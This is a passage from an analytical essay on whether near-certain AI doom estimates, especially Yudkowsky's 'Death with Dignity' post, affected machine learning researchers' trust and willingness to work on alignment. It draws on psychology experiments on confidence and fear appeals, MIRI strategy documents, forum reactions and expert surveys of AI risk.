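The groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. They differed mostly over timing. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping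 the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* drew on 22 participants, too few to show what forecasters in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped choose the worried group, and the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, against 31 for the worried group. One reader also found the focus on extinction misleading, because he thought other extremely bad outcomes were several times more likely. The study didn't examine near-certain estimates or machine learning researchers' willingness to work on alignment. But if people with estimates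 of 20% and 0.12% can find so little to test by 2030, the difficulty can't come only from how high Yudkowsky's estimate is.

### Unfalsifiability and fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that no action can change the outcome, and a fatalistic prediction can still be testable. If an astronomer announced that a comet would destroy the Earth next Tuesday whatever anyone did, the claim would be fatalistic, but anyone could check it. A belief can also be untestable without being fatalistic, such as the belief that undetectable aliens will destroy the Earth unless people are kinder to one another.

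When he wrote *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thought that enough time and retries would make alignment possible, so a researcher who finds his theory hard to test has no reason to conclude that nothing can be done. This difficulty may even suggest a project, since an experiment on which pessimists and optimists predicted different results would be useful to both. Barnett and colleagues replied at length, though they wrote that the lack of a testable theory made a reply "inherently difficult". But they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they had more reason to reply than most machine learning researchers do.

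## Does near-certainty make a speaker more credible or less?

A machine learning researcher who can't test Yudkowsky's estimate may judge Yudkowsky instead, partly by how sure he sounds. When he first met one reporter, for example, he said there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. Listeners might take such a figure as a sign that he knows something they don't, or that he reasons badly.

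Psychologists have often tested whether an adviser's confidence makes people believe them, on subjects such as share prices and court testimony. But nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that varied a speaker's stated p(doom) and measured how credible the speaker seemed.

### Candour without much hope of persuading

In the Dignity post, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen in the end to those who understood the danger, because more comforting voices would better suit the politics of the week. He still wanted people to speak plainly, because lies destroy the trust that cooperation needs and because people who never discuss a danger can't deal with it. Both reasons hold even if candour makes a speaker less credible to most listeners.

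Yudkowsky also foresaw that visible panic would discredit the belief in doom, and some readers thought the post was an emotional outburst. One reader was disappointed to see him "doomposting" and thought he was writing partly as therapy. Another trusted him more than an unknown commenter because he had spent many hours over 15 years trying to help people work on the problem. His colleague Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky's views came mostly from his own thinking and from textbooks, and that he was "still some guy who can be wrong about things".

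Bensinger also thought one reader wanted people to meet a higher standard before publishing a high p(doom) than a low one. He objected that both are claims about the world, so an ideal reasoner would be as wary of an optimist as of a pessimist, and that a stricter rule for pessimists might make people hide alarming views. The reader denied wanting such a rule and said the complaint was that Yudkowsky had given a very extreme estimate without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind. That was a fair criticism at the time, two months before *AGI Ruin* was published.

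Very low estimates can be just as extreme. LeCun's figure of 0.01% is about 13 bits from even odds, compared with less than seven for 99%. When a commenter in effect put the chance of human-level AI at one in a million, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that this was like claiming to be able to write a million predictions about a notoriously difficult field, enough to fill *War and Peace* 27 times, and get only one wrong.

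The same exercise is awkward for Yudkowsky. Someone who is 99% sure should expect only one in a hundred comparable forecasts to be wrong. He has been wrong about nanotechnology and about when his team would build superintelligence, though he was young when he made those forecasts and doesn't seem to have assigned a 99% probability to either.

Applying equal scrutiny to high and low estimates doesn't make them equally plausible. A listener may reasonably ask, as Karnofsky did, for more evidence of a specific catastrophe than of its absence. Yudkowsky's figure is also unusual among people who take the danger seriously. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. An outsider who knows this has a reason to doubt a 99% estimate before hearing the argument for it.

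### Whom did MIRI want to convince?

When Yudkowsky published the "Death with Dignity" post, MIRI still aimed its outreach mostly at technical people. By the end of 2024, it focused on telling policymakers and the public that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, had described the intended audiences that May in *MIRI 2024 communications strategy*. She most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, followed by some of their advisers, particularly people with national security experience who thought carefully about risk. She also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. She would have liked to persuade officially recognised AI experts in general, but didn't expect to convince a large majority of them and didn't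 think MIRI had to.

Duleba did not want to abandon highly technical people. She wrote that they were MIRI's strongest advocates and the least likely to fall for a charismatic campaign for the opposing view. She also wanted them to put MIRI's claims "on trial", because only they could hold MIRI to a high enough standard.

Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay close to respectable opinion, and avoid spending credibility on sounding weird. She rejected the advice for three reasons:

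- Other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public.
- Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them.
- Politicians will not agree to anything as drastic as a worldwide shutdown unless they hear the full reason for it.

She thought the third reason was probably the most important. It applies much less to machine learning researchers, who don't have to believe that doom is nearly certain to start an alignment project. A 10% risk and a promising problem might be enough. Thiergart's dissent from MIRI's strategy fits this audience better. MIRI's public communication used philosophical arguments, and she wanted stronger technical ones, ideally based on experiments, for scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies.

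Duleba accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, but she expected it to keep its reputation for straight talk. She had little data, and wrote that it was hard to measure how well op-eds, podcasts and interviews worked.

Her colleagues also disagreed about audiences. Mitchell Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the staff agreed about the danger and the need for a global halt but had surprisingly different views on how people would respond to the message. Senior staff knew many of the ways clever people misunderstood MIRI's arguments, while newer writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to mainstream audiences. People in each group often doubted the other's approach would work. Duleba held long conversations with people who knew different amounts about AI risk, and another writer tried services for testing messages quickly. They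 ended the year with new hypotheses that still needed testing.

MIRI has also issued blunt warnings without giving a percentage. *The Problem*, its introduction to the subject, calls human extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2025) called the default outcome "lethal" but added that the situation was not hopeless, because people could still stop anyone from creating superintelligence. A reader of either document would know that MIRI was very worried and what it wanted people to do, but would have no figure such as 99.5% to argue about.

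### Soares's case for courage

Soares (2025) made the fullest argument that bluntness works in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published that summer, shortly before the book appeared. He argued that listeners pick up a speaker's attitude. People who seem ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone encourage others to treat the belief as shameful, while those who treat it as an obvious, serious threat are more likely to get a serious response.

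He described a dinner where he had urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iranians build nuclear weapons. The official was much more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, and thought the process could start in as little as three years.

Soares's better evidence was the response to advance copies of the book. As he remembered it, he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time to read it. Soares and Yudkowsky could reach some other people, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, only through distant acquaintances. Nearly all of these people took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book. Most of the famous people they cold-emailed didn't reply.

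The results within AI were much worse: "Most people who work in AI declined to comment". They may have disliked the message, wanted to avoid trouble with an employer, or been busy. Whatever the reason, the response doesn't show that bluntness persuaded machine learning researchers. The endorsements from outside AI are also limited evidence, because someone can call a book important without agreeing with its title, and Soares had no milder version to compare it with.

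Soares acknowledged a similar problem when discussing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had wanted the bill to be explicit about extinction. A friend who helped draft it thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that a bolder version would have done worse. Soares thought it failed to convey the real danger because it asked for little more than annual reports. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations.

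One critic of the essay thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI systems had improved. Soares agreed that this was part of the reason, but said congressional staff had been receptive since he began meeting them in summer 2023. He also thought outspoken people deserved some credit. These causes are hard to separate because everyone involved is watching AI improve.

#### Courage and overconfidence

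Soares was defending plain content, not an arrogant manner. In a footnote, he accepted that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can annoy listeners and cause a backlash. He was happy for a speaker to tell a senator that agreement wasn't required, as long as the speaker named the real worry. One of his examples was "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." A commenter noticed that his good examples used "I" and left the listener free to disagree, while his bad ones assumed agreement.

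Another commenter disagreed that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but still liked the advice. A speaker could calmly say that existential catastrophe is a real threat and that society should do more about it. Courage in Soares's sense therefore doesn't require a near-certain estimate.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed but warned against treating a disputed belief as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and may feel unable to ask why anyone should believe the claim. He had made this mistake himself in a talk, where he hoped the audience would push back but didn't make that clear enough.

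Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty or talk down to people. He worried about experts who get so caught up in whether the risk is 25% or above 90% that they sound unsure about everything. He wanted them to start with what both groups could agree on, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

One participant who identified with the 25% view disagreed that both groups could simply tell people the race should stop. On that view, a badly designed halt could make many possible futures much worse, so the participant wouldn't call for one without specifying what it should involve. The size of the estimate affected what this person would recommend, so leaving it out would have hidden a real disagreement.

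### What happens when advisers sound certain?

The experiments offer some support to both sides. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other gave probabilities that were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In the two that examined perceived knowledge, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Psychologists call this use of confidence to judge knowledge the confidence heuristic.

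Don Moore of Carnegie Mellon University found something similar when people had money at stake. *Being An Expert Doesn't Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) quotes a *New Scientist* account of his experiment. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They preferred confident advisers and would even forgive a poor record. Moore argued that this preference can push competing advisers to exaggerate more and more.

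But overconfidence can make a speaker less credible. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses. An error damaged a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one.

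A made-up example shows why. Suppose a speaker calls several claims 90% likely, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is well calibrated. If the speaker is overconfident, only 60% of the claims will come true. A wrong claim is then four times as likely from an overconfident speaker as from a calibrated one, so one mistake lowers the listener's estimate from 50% to 20%. A correct claim would raise it only to 60%. After one mistake, it takes four correct claims to bring the estimate back above 50%.

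Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to reconcile the two sets of results. In their first study, accurate advisers gained credibility by showing confidence, but confident and inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings. In the second, where information about accuracy was unavailable or had to be paid for, people trusted confident advisers. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's record. Sah and her colleagues suspected that Tenney's participants had found it easier to judge calibration than Price and Stone's had.

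Confidence therefore seems to persuade people until they can easily check whether it is justified. Nobody could check after an extinction, so on these results alone a near-certain speaker should be persuasive.

A speaker can sound confident without claiming certainty about the outcome. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants rated confident advisers more highly than those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't dislike advisers for giving numerical probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice. Someone who firmly says that the risk is at least 20%, and explains why, might therefore lose little credibility by not saying 99%.

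### Would machine learning researchers respond in the same way?

Volunteers guessing a stranger's weight have little reason to think they know better than their adviser, but machine learning researchers often have their own opinion of AI risk and know more than Yudkowsky about training neural networks. To a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 5%, an estimate of 99% may look like a bigger mistake than one of 20%.

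Machine learning researchers may also judge confidence differently from most participants. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The effect appeared in areas including financial advice and sports, but disappeared when there were signs that the situation was highly predictable. If machine learning researchers tend to be reflective and consider the future of AI hard to predict, near-certainty would count against a speaker. Yudkowsky would first have to convince them that the outcome is much easier to predict than the route to it.

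The same research found that advisers could seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to another, even if they were less confident on average. Yudkowsky varied his in the Dignity post, where he was almost sure of the outcome but put a question mark after his guess that restraint by two companies would gain only a year. A researcher who has heard only the 99.5% figure doesn't see this variation.

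Researchers can't check the main prediction either, but they can check claims close to it. If they find a mistake in what Yudkowsky says about gradient descent, or know about his failed forecasts, Tenney's results suggest that his confidence will make him lose more credibility. If they don't look, they may still rely on the confidence heuristic. The Harvard audience's reaction to Soares fits this pattern, since newcomers moved towards his view and self-described experts hardly moved. But the experts had less to learn, and Soares's confidence was only one part of a long event.

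More evidence about how hard alignment is could arrive before anyone builds superintelligence. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update worried about what would happen if alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, whether the progress was real or an illusion that most people couldn't recognise. If MIRI had staked everything on alignment being hard, the commenter thought, it could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. One reply said that MIRI did not rest its whole case on that claim, but still wanted to make the claim because it believed it. Another commenter thought MIRI was right to say what it believed, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it turned out to be wrong about how hard alignment is.

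## Does hopelessness turn people away from alignment work?

A machine learning researcher could believe Yudkowsky and still decide to work on something else. In his "Death with Dignity" post, he told readers that everyone would almost certainly die and that the best-known alignment research would not prevent it. A researcher who believed both claims would have little reason to leave an established field and risk an academic career for years of work that would probably save nobody.

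That conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because new research might succeed where existing research fails. A newcomer could decide that the problem is hopeless, or that the experts aren't on track to solve it and more people need to try. Readers of the post reported both reactions. Since at least 1953, psychologists have also studied how people respond to frightening messages, though mostly messages about health.

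### Threat and efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model of how people respond to frightening messages. In the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether an effective remedy exists (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out themselves (self-efficacy).

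People who see a good remedy try to deal with the danger, which Witte called danger control. People who don't see one try to deal with their fear instead. This fear control includes resisting the message, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described similar reactions in 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that some people stopped paying attention, some became aggressive towards the speaker, and some forgot the message or played down the threat.

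Applied to the Dignity post, the model gives a discouraging prediction:

| Judgement | A vaccination campaign | A machine learning researcher reading the Dignity post |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The disease can kill | Everyone dies |
| Susceptibility | You could catch it | "Everyone" includes the reader |
| Response efficacy | The vaccine works | Known research plans will almost certainly fail |
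| Self-efficacy | You can get it at a nearby clinic | No clear place to start |

Yudkowsky's answer to hopelessness was to have people aim for dignity instead of survival. This helps only readers who come to care about dignity as he defined it, and leaves those who want to survive, or to see their children grow up, without a remedy.

### What experiments on fear have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the frightening message moved people towards what it recommended.

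| Type of message | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

These effects are fairly small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means that a random person from the frightened group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The figure is 62% when the message includes a statement about efficacy and 56% when it doesn't.

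In their meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average. That counts against the claim that scaring people drives them away, but leaving out a statement about efficacy is much milder than denying that any remedy works. An anti-smoking poster can leave out the benefits of quitting because smokers already know them, whereas Yudkowsky told readers that the remedies they had heard of would fail. In one pair of samples in the meta-analysis, the threat had almost no effect (−0.01) on 277 people when efficacy was low and a large effect (0.81) on 278 people when it was high.

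Peters, Ruiter and Kok used a stricter test in *Threatening communication*, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. That is a small number of studies, but behaviour matters more here than attitudes, since a researcher can agree that AI is dangerous and never work on alignment. Witte and Allen, in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), had also found that behaviour changed most when a strong threat came with high efficacy.

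The difference between attitudes and behaviour also appears in research on vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but in that one study adding one made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

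Another result from Tannenbaum and colleagues bears more directly on whether 99% works worse than 20%. In 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or harm is possible. But the experiments varied how frightening a message was, not the stated probability of disaster. A vivid description of a 20% risk might frighten people more than a bare figure of 99%.

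Most of the participants were also unlike machine learning researchers choosing a topic. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples, and 202 samples concerned health. Getting a vaccine takes a few minutes and protects the person who gets it, whereas an alignment project takes years and one researcher's work hardly changes their own chance of survival. Researchers can also judge whether a project looks promising, so a reassuring sentence at the end of a warning would probably affect them less than it affects a patient.

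### Doom and gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can solve it and people disagree about whether it is too late. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature.

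The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message. But it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task of picking out certain numbers on a screen. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page people completed, up to eight pages. The message also seemed to lower support for climate policies among people who started out sceptical or unsure.

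Vlasceanu and colleagues suggested that people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against such an enormous problem, and so learned to be helpless. If machine learning researchers react the same way, a near-certain doom estimate could get them talking about AI risk but make them less likely to work on it.

However, the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so people may have run out of time or patience. Two of them were also hardly hopeless, since one invited people to join others in acting and the other asked them to write a letter to a child about what they were doing for the climate. After adjusting for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues still found that some messages reduced planting, but they couldn't establish that hopelessness was the cause.

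The participants also mostly believed in climate change already, averaging about 86 on a 100-point scale, whereas machine learning researchers disagree widely about extinction from AI. The drop in policy support among doubters may therefore be more relevant to these researchers than the average results. Even so, declining to spend a few more minutes on a screen task is a much smaller decision than declining to change careers.

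### What readers of the post reported

The comments under the Dignity post include the most direct evidence that hopelessness can motivate people. One reader wrote that the post and a research report whose strategy seemed unworkable had shown that "we actually have no idea what to do" and had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". This reader had apparently been counting on experts to deal with the problem. Another reader described having the same experience and deciding to change direction in life quite radically.

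Witte's model fits these readers if they believed they could contribute something the experts had missed, because their self-efficacy would then have been high even though they thought little of the existing plans. People who enjoy difficult unsolved problems may react this way more often than patients do, and many machine learning researchers presumably enjoy such problems. Neither reader said whether they were a machine learning researcher.

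Other readers felt worse after reading the post. One said it had brought them to tears and guessed that 10–40% of AI researchers who deal with such ideas daily might be badly hurt by them. In the most popular objection, a reader said that aiming for a dignified death was "on an emotional level" the same as giving up, and expected to work less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future. Someone else suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the estimated probability of doom unchanged.

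A few readers found the pessimism a relief. One compared it to falling out of an illusion and landing on solid ground, and thought people could be more creative once they no longer had to believe that things would work out. Bensinger didn't expect one attitude to suit everyone. He thought Yudkowsky's approach could make some people lose motivation, while others could lose touch with reality if they took the opposite approach.

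A climate activist who joined the discussion said despair had become a major threat to their movement because some members were too depressed to do anything. The movement had responded with training and events, and by asking people which useful work they found sustainable. Members had found they didn't need optimism to keep going. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people can work without expecting success, but it also suggests that they need a lot of help to do so.

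The person who most clearly needed a next step was a self-described layperson who had followed AI safety for a long time. This reader couldn't judge which experts to believe, and thought the prevailing advice was to quit their job and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning. Several people replied that this was unnecessary and pointed to grants for learning new skills, careers advisers, and jobs in software engineering and operations at safety organisations. In Witte's terms, they supplied the self-efficacy that the post lacked. One commenter gave a fatalistic answer, to quit the job anyway and "enjoy the sunshine while you still can".

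Another commenter said their brother refused to engage with the subject at all. The brother saw Yudkowsky as a respected alarmist but found him "culty" and obviously wrong. His main examples were Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it, and Yudkowsky's secrecy about role-playing exercises in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. Both examples were more than a decade old, so this is better evidence of distrust than of hopelessness. The account is also second-hand, and the commenter didn't say what the brother did for a living.

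All these accounts come from people who followed a specialist forum closely, or from their relatives. A machine learning researcher who read the summary, felt there was no point and closed the page would probably not have commented. No one seems to have checked whether the readers who decided to work on alignment went on to do it.

### Were the verdicts worse than the forecast?

Some of the discouragement came from what Yudkowsky said about other people's research, and it began before the Dignity post. In November 2021 an alignment researcher complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly everyone in the field. The researcher wrote that newcomers looked to him for guidance because he had founded the field, and came away thinking that nobody was doing valuable work. The researcher also blamed MIRI's earlier emphasis on formal mathematics, and had mentored three people who wrongly believed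 they needed very advanced maths to contribute anything.

The complaint's author thought people on the forum where the discussion took place underestimated "how repelling this whole attitude has been for years" to most people outside MIRI's circle. When talking to people in machine learning, alignment researchers had to make clear that they didn't share MIRI's apparent contempt for experiments. The author had heard this from several people with machine learning backgrounds and thought it was a major reason others didn't take alignment seriously or want to work on it.

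This testimony comes closest to the researchers in question, but the objection was to contempt, not to a high p(doom). Someone could praise or scorn experimental work whether they put the chance of doom at 5% or 99%. Yudkowsky combined a very high estimate with harsh verdicts, so this complaint doesn't show how much harm the estimate did by itself.

Bensinger replied that the complaint misrepresented Yudkowsky, who had said that most of the work seemed "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", not that everyone was a fraud. Yudkowsky also considered MIRI's own work inadequate. Bensinger defended the right to say that one's field is in a bad state, arguing that social pressure to keep quiet about it makes a science less healthy.

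The researcher partly conceded, and admitted to having written out of frustration while close to burnout from overwork. The researcher had first taken the dismissals to mean that the work had no value and the people doing it only pretended to care. On reflection, the researcher took them to mean that the work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution much closer. Another participant thought Bensinger had a poor sense of how MIRI looked from outside, and wasn't surprised that someone could sincerely believe the harsher reading. If a person already working on alignment could misread Yudkowsky so badly, a machine learning researcher with less context could easily do the same.

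### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish tried to keep Yudkowsky's strategy but make it less demoralising. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that would rescue a player who is otherwise going to lose. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more slowly, so it is better to work out which unlikely draws could still win the game and play as if one of them might come. Ladish recommended the same attitude to AI risk, which meant looking for alignment methods that might work, finding exceptionally talented researchers, and seeking policies that could provide more time.

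He didn't dispute that the odds were terrible, but he thought "dignity" made people picture a terminally ill patient accepting death, while "outs" made them picture an alert player still trying to win.

Several commenters doubted that the comparison worked. A card player knows which cards are in the deck, whereas nobody knows what could save humanity from AI, so people might mistake a bad plan for an out or overlook better plans. One commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way. Another defended "dignity" as easier to use, because a person may be able to see that one plan is more dignified than another even if every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%.

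Ladish accepted some of this and admitted that he didn't know of any outs himself, though he was working on things that one might require. His framing therefore gives people a reason to search for a remedy but no assurance that one exists, so it solves only half of the problem in Witte's model.

Ladish still thought that too few good plans were a bigger problem than too many reckless ones. He had recently talked to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had "taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure. Ladish didn't name the researcher and wasn't sure how large the effect was. If the effect is real, even someone who already has the skills and a job in alignment could lose heart.

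### Has pessimism made anyone leave?

No survey appears to have asked alignment researchers whether very high estimates of doom affected their motivation or contributed to burnout, and there doesn't seem to be a collection of exit interviews with people who left the field. The closest thing to a public example is Yudkowsky, who eased off as his estimate of humanity's chance of survival fell, though he was also partly burned out.

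The reasons machine learning researchers gave Gates for not working on alignment offer little support for the idea that hopelessness is the main obstacle. Some doubted they could contribute because they felt too far from the forefront of the research, but a belief that everyone is doomed was not among the main reasons. The interviews took place before the Dignity post appeared, and people who thought the problem was hopeless may not have said so. Still, the answers suggest that most of these researchers already had reasons other than hopelessness to stay away.

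### From certain doom to conditional doom

In the summary of the "Death with Dignity" post, Yudkowsky treated survival as unattainable. His later predictions were conditional, as in the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their proposed remedy is to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

If there is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 99% chance that it then kills everyone, humanity has about an 11% chance of survival, leaving other dangers aside. Lowering the chance that anyone builds it from 90% to 89% would raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Alignment researchers would have to double the chance of surviving superintelligence, from 1% to 2%, to achieve roughly the same.

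The conditional claim therefore restores efficacy mainly to people who can help bring about a halt. A citizen who accepts it knows what to ask for and can write to a politician, sign a petition or vote accordingly. These are one-time actions, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that frightening messages worked better for such actions. Success is still far from certain, since MIRI itself thought in 2024 that efforts to change policy would very probably fail.

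For alignment researchers, the claim is almost as discouraging as the Dignity post if developers keep going. It is more encouraging if governments agree to halt development, because Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible with enough time and the chance to learn from mistakes. A researcher could then see a halt and alignment work as parts of one plan, since a halt would give alignment work time to succeed.

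Researchers who make AI systems more capable face the hardest request, because they are asked to stop that work. Quitting alone is a large sacrifice with low response efficacy. It would achieve little if others carried on, as the word "anyone" in the title implies. Publicly supporting a halt that binds every company is a smaller sacrifice and might achieve more.

People also tend to take pride in their work. Tannenbaum and colleagues separately analyzed messages that asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning or driving in a way they were proud of. When such messages mentioned death, the average effect was −0.11, the only negative average among the combinations they tested. It came from 18 samples, and the confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could easily be zero or positive. A commenter on the Dignity post had noticed something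 similar in conversation, that the people who actively disliked Yudkowsky were mostly those already set on a path he was telling them to leave.

Asking capabilities researchers to move into alignment is easier on their pride, since the new work would use many of the same skills. Hobbhahn had the most success with such suggestions. But researchers who have just heard that alignment will almost certainly fail without a halt may not find the new job very attractive.

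## Did machine learning researchers' concern fall after April 2022?

In the largest surveys, machine learning researchers' concern about AI mostly held steady until 2023 and then rose a little, though one measure fell. Concern might have fallen after April 2022 if the "Death with Dignity" post had put off large numbers of researchers, but the surveys were too far apart to show the effect of any single post.

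### Four rounds of one survey

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues write to everyone they can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. These were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences at first, and six venues from 2023. Most questions stay the same from round to round.

Since 2022, Grace's team has asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In every round, it has also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the risk figures below for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news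 article about the results Grace's team published that September.

| Round | People in the analysis | Median risk | Mean risk | Want safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Not asked | Not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 72% |

The 2022 round ran that summer, a few months after the Dignity post, and the only round before the post was in 2016. Another question appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace's team asked people to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. The median chance people gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in all three rounds.

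Baobao Zhang and colleagues partly fill the gap with a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers. The median answer to a similar question was 2%, but the wording differed, so a rise from 2% to 5% may not be real. About two-thirds wanted society to give AI safety more priority, so most of the growth in support for safety research had probably happened by 2019, well before the post, and the post did not visibly reverse it.

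#### The measure that fell

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the share who called alignment one of the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%.

This is the best survey evidence for the view that researchers turned away, but it could also reflect a shift away from extreme predictions in general. Grace and colleagues found that people had also become slightly less likely to predict extremely good outcomes, and being tired of hearing about doom would not obviously cause that. The mean answer to the direct question about extinction rose only slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, but just 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise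 of about four.

#### The rise in 2024

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates how much opinion changed. People favor round numbers and rarely answer 7%, so when slightly less than half of the answers are 10% or higher, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. A version of the question that mentioned people losing control of AI already had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023.

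The means are a better guide. Grace's team used three versions of the extinction question in 2023, and pooling them gives a mean of about 16.6%. The pooled mean for 2024 was 18.2%. If the mix of versions was similar in both years, this small increase is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

Researchers' opinions about how fast AI should develop changed even less. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress. In 2024 both figures were 34%, according to Portfolio, although the share wanting much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

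Their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task changed much more. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance of happening moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, then to 2042. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, researchers came to expect this 13 years sooner, but their median risk estimate stayed at 5%.

### Who stopped answering?

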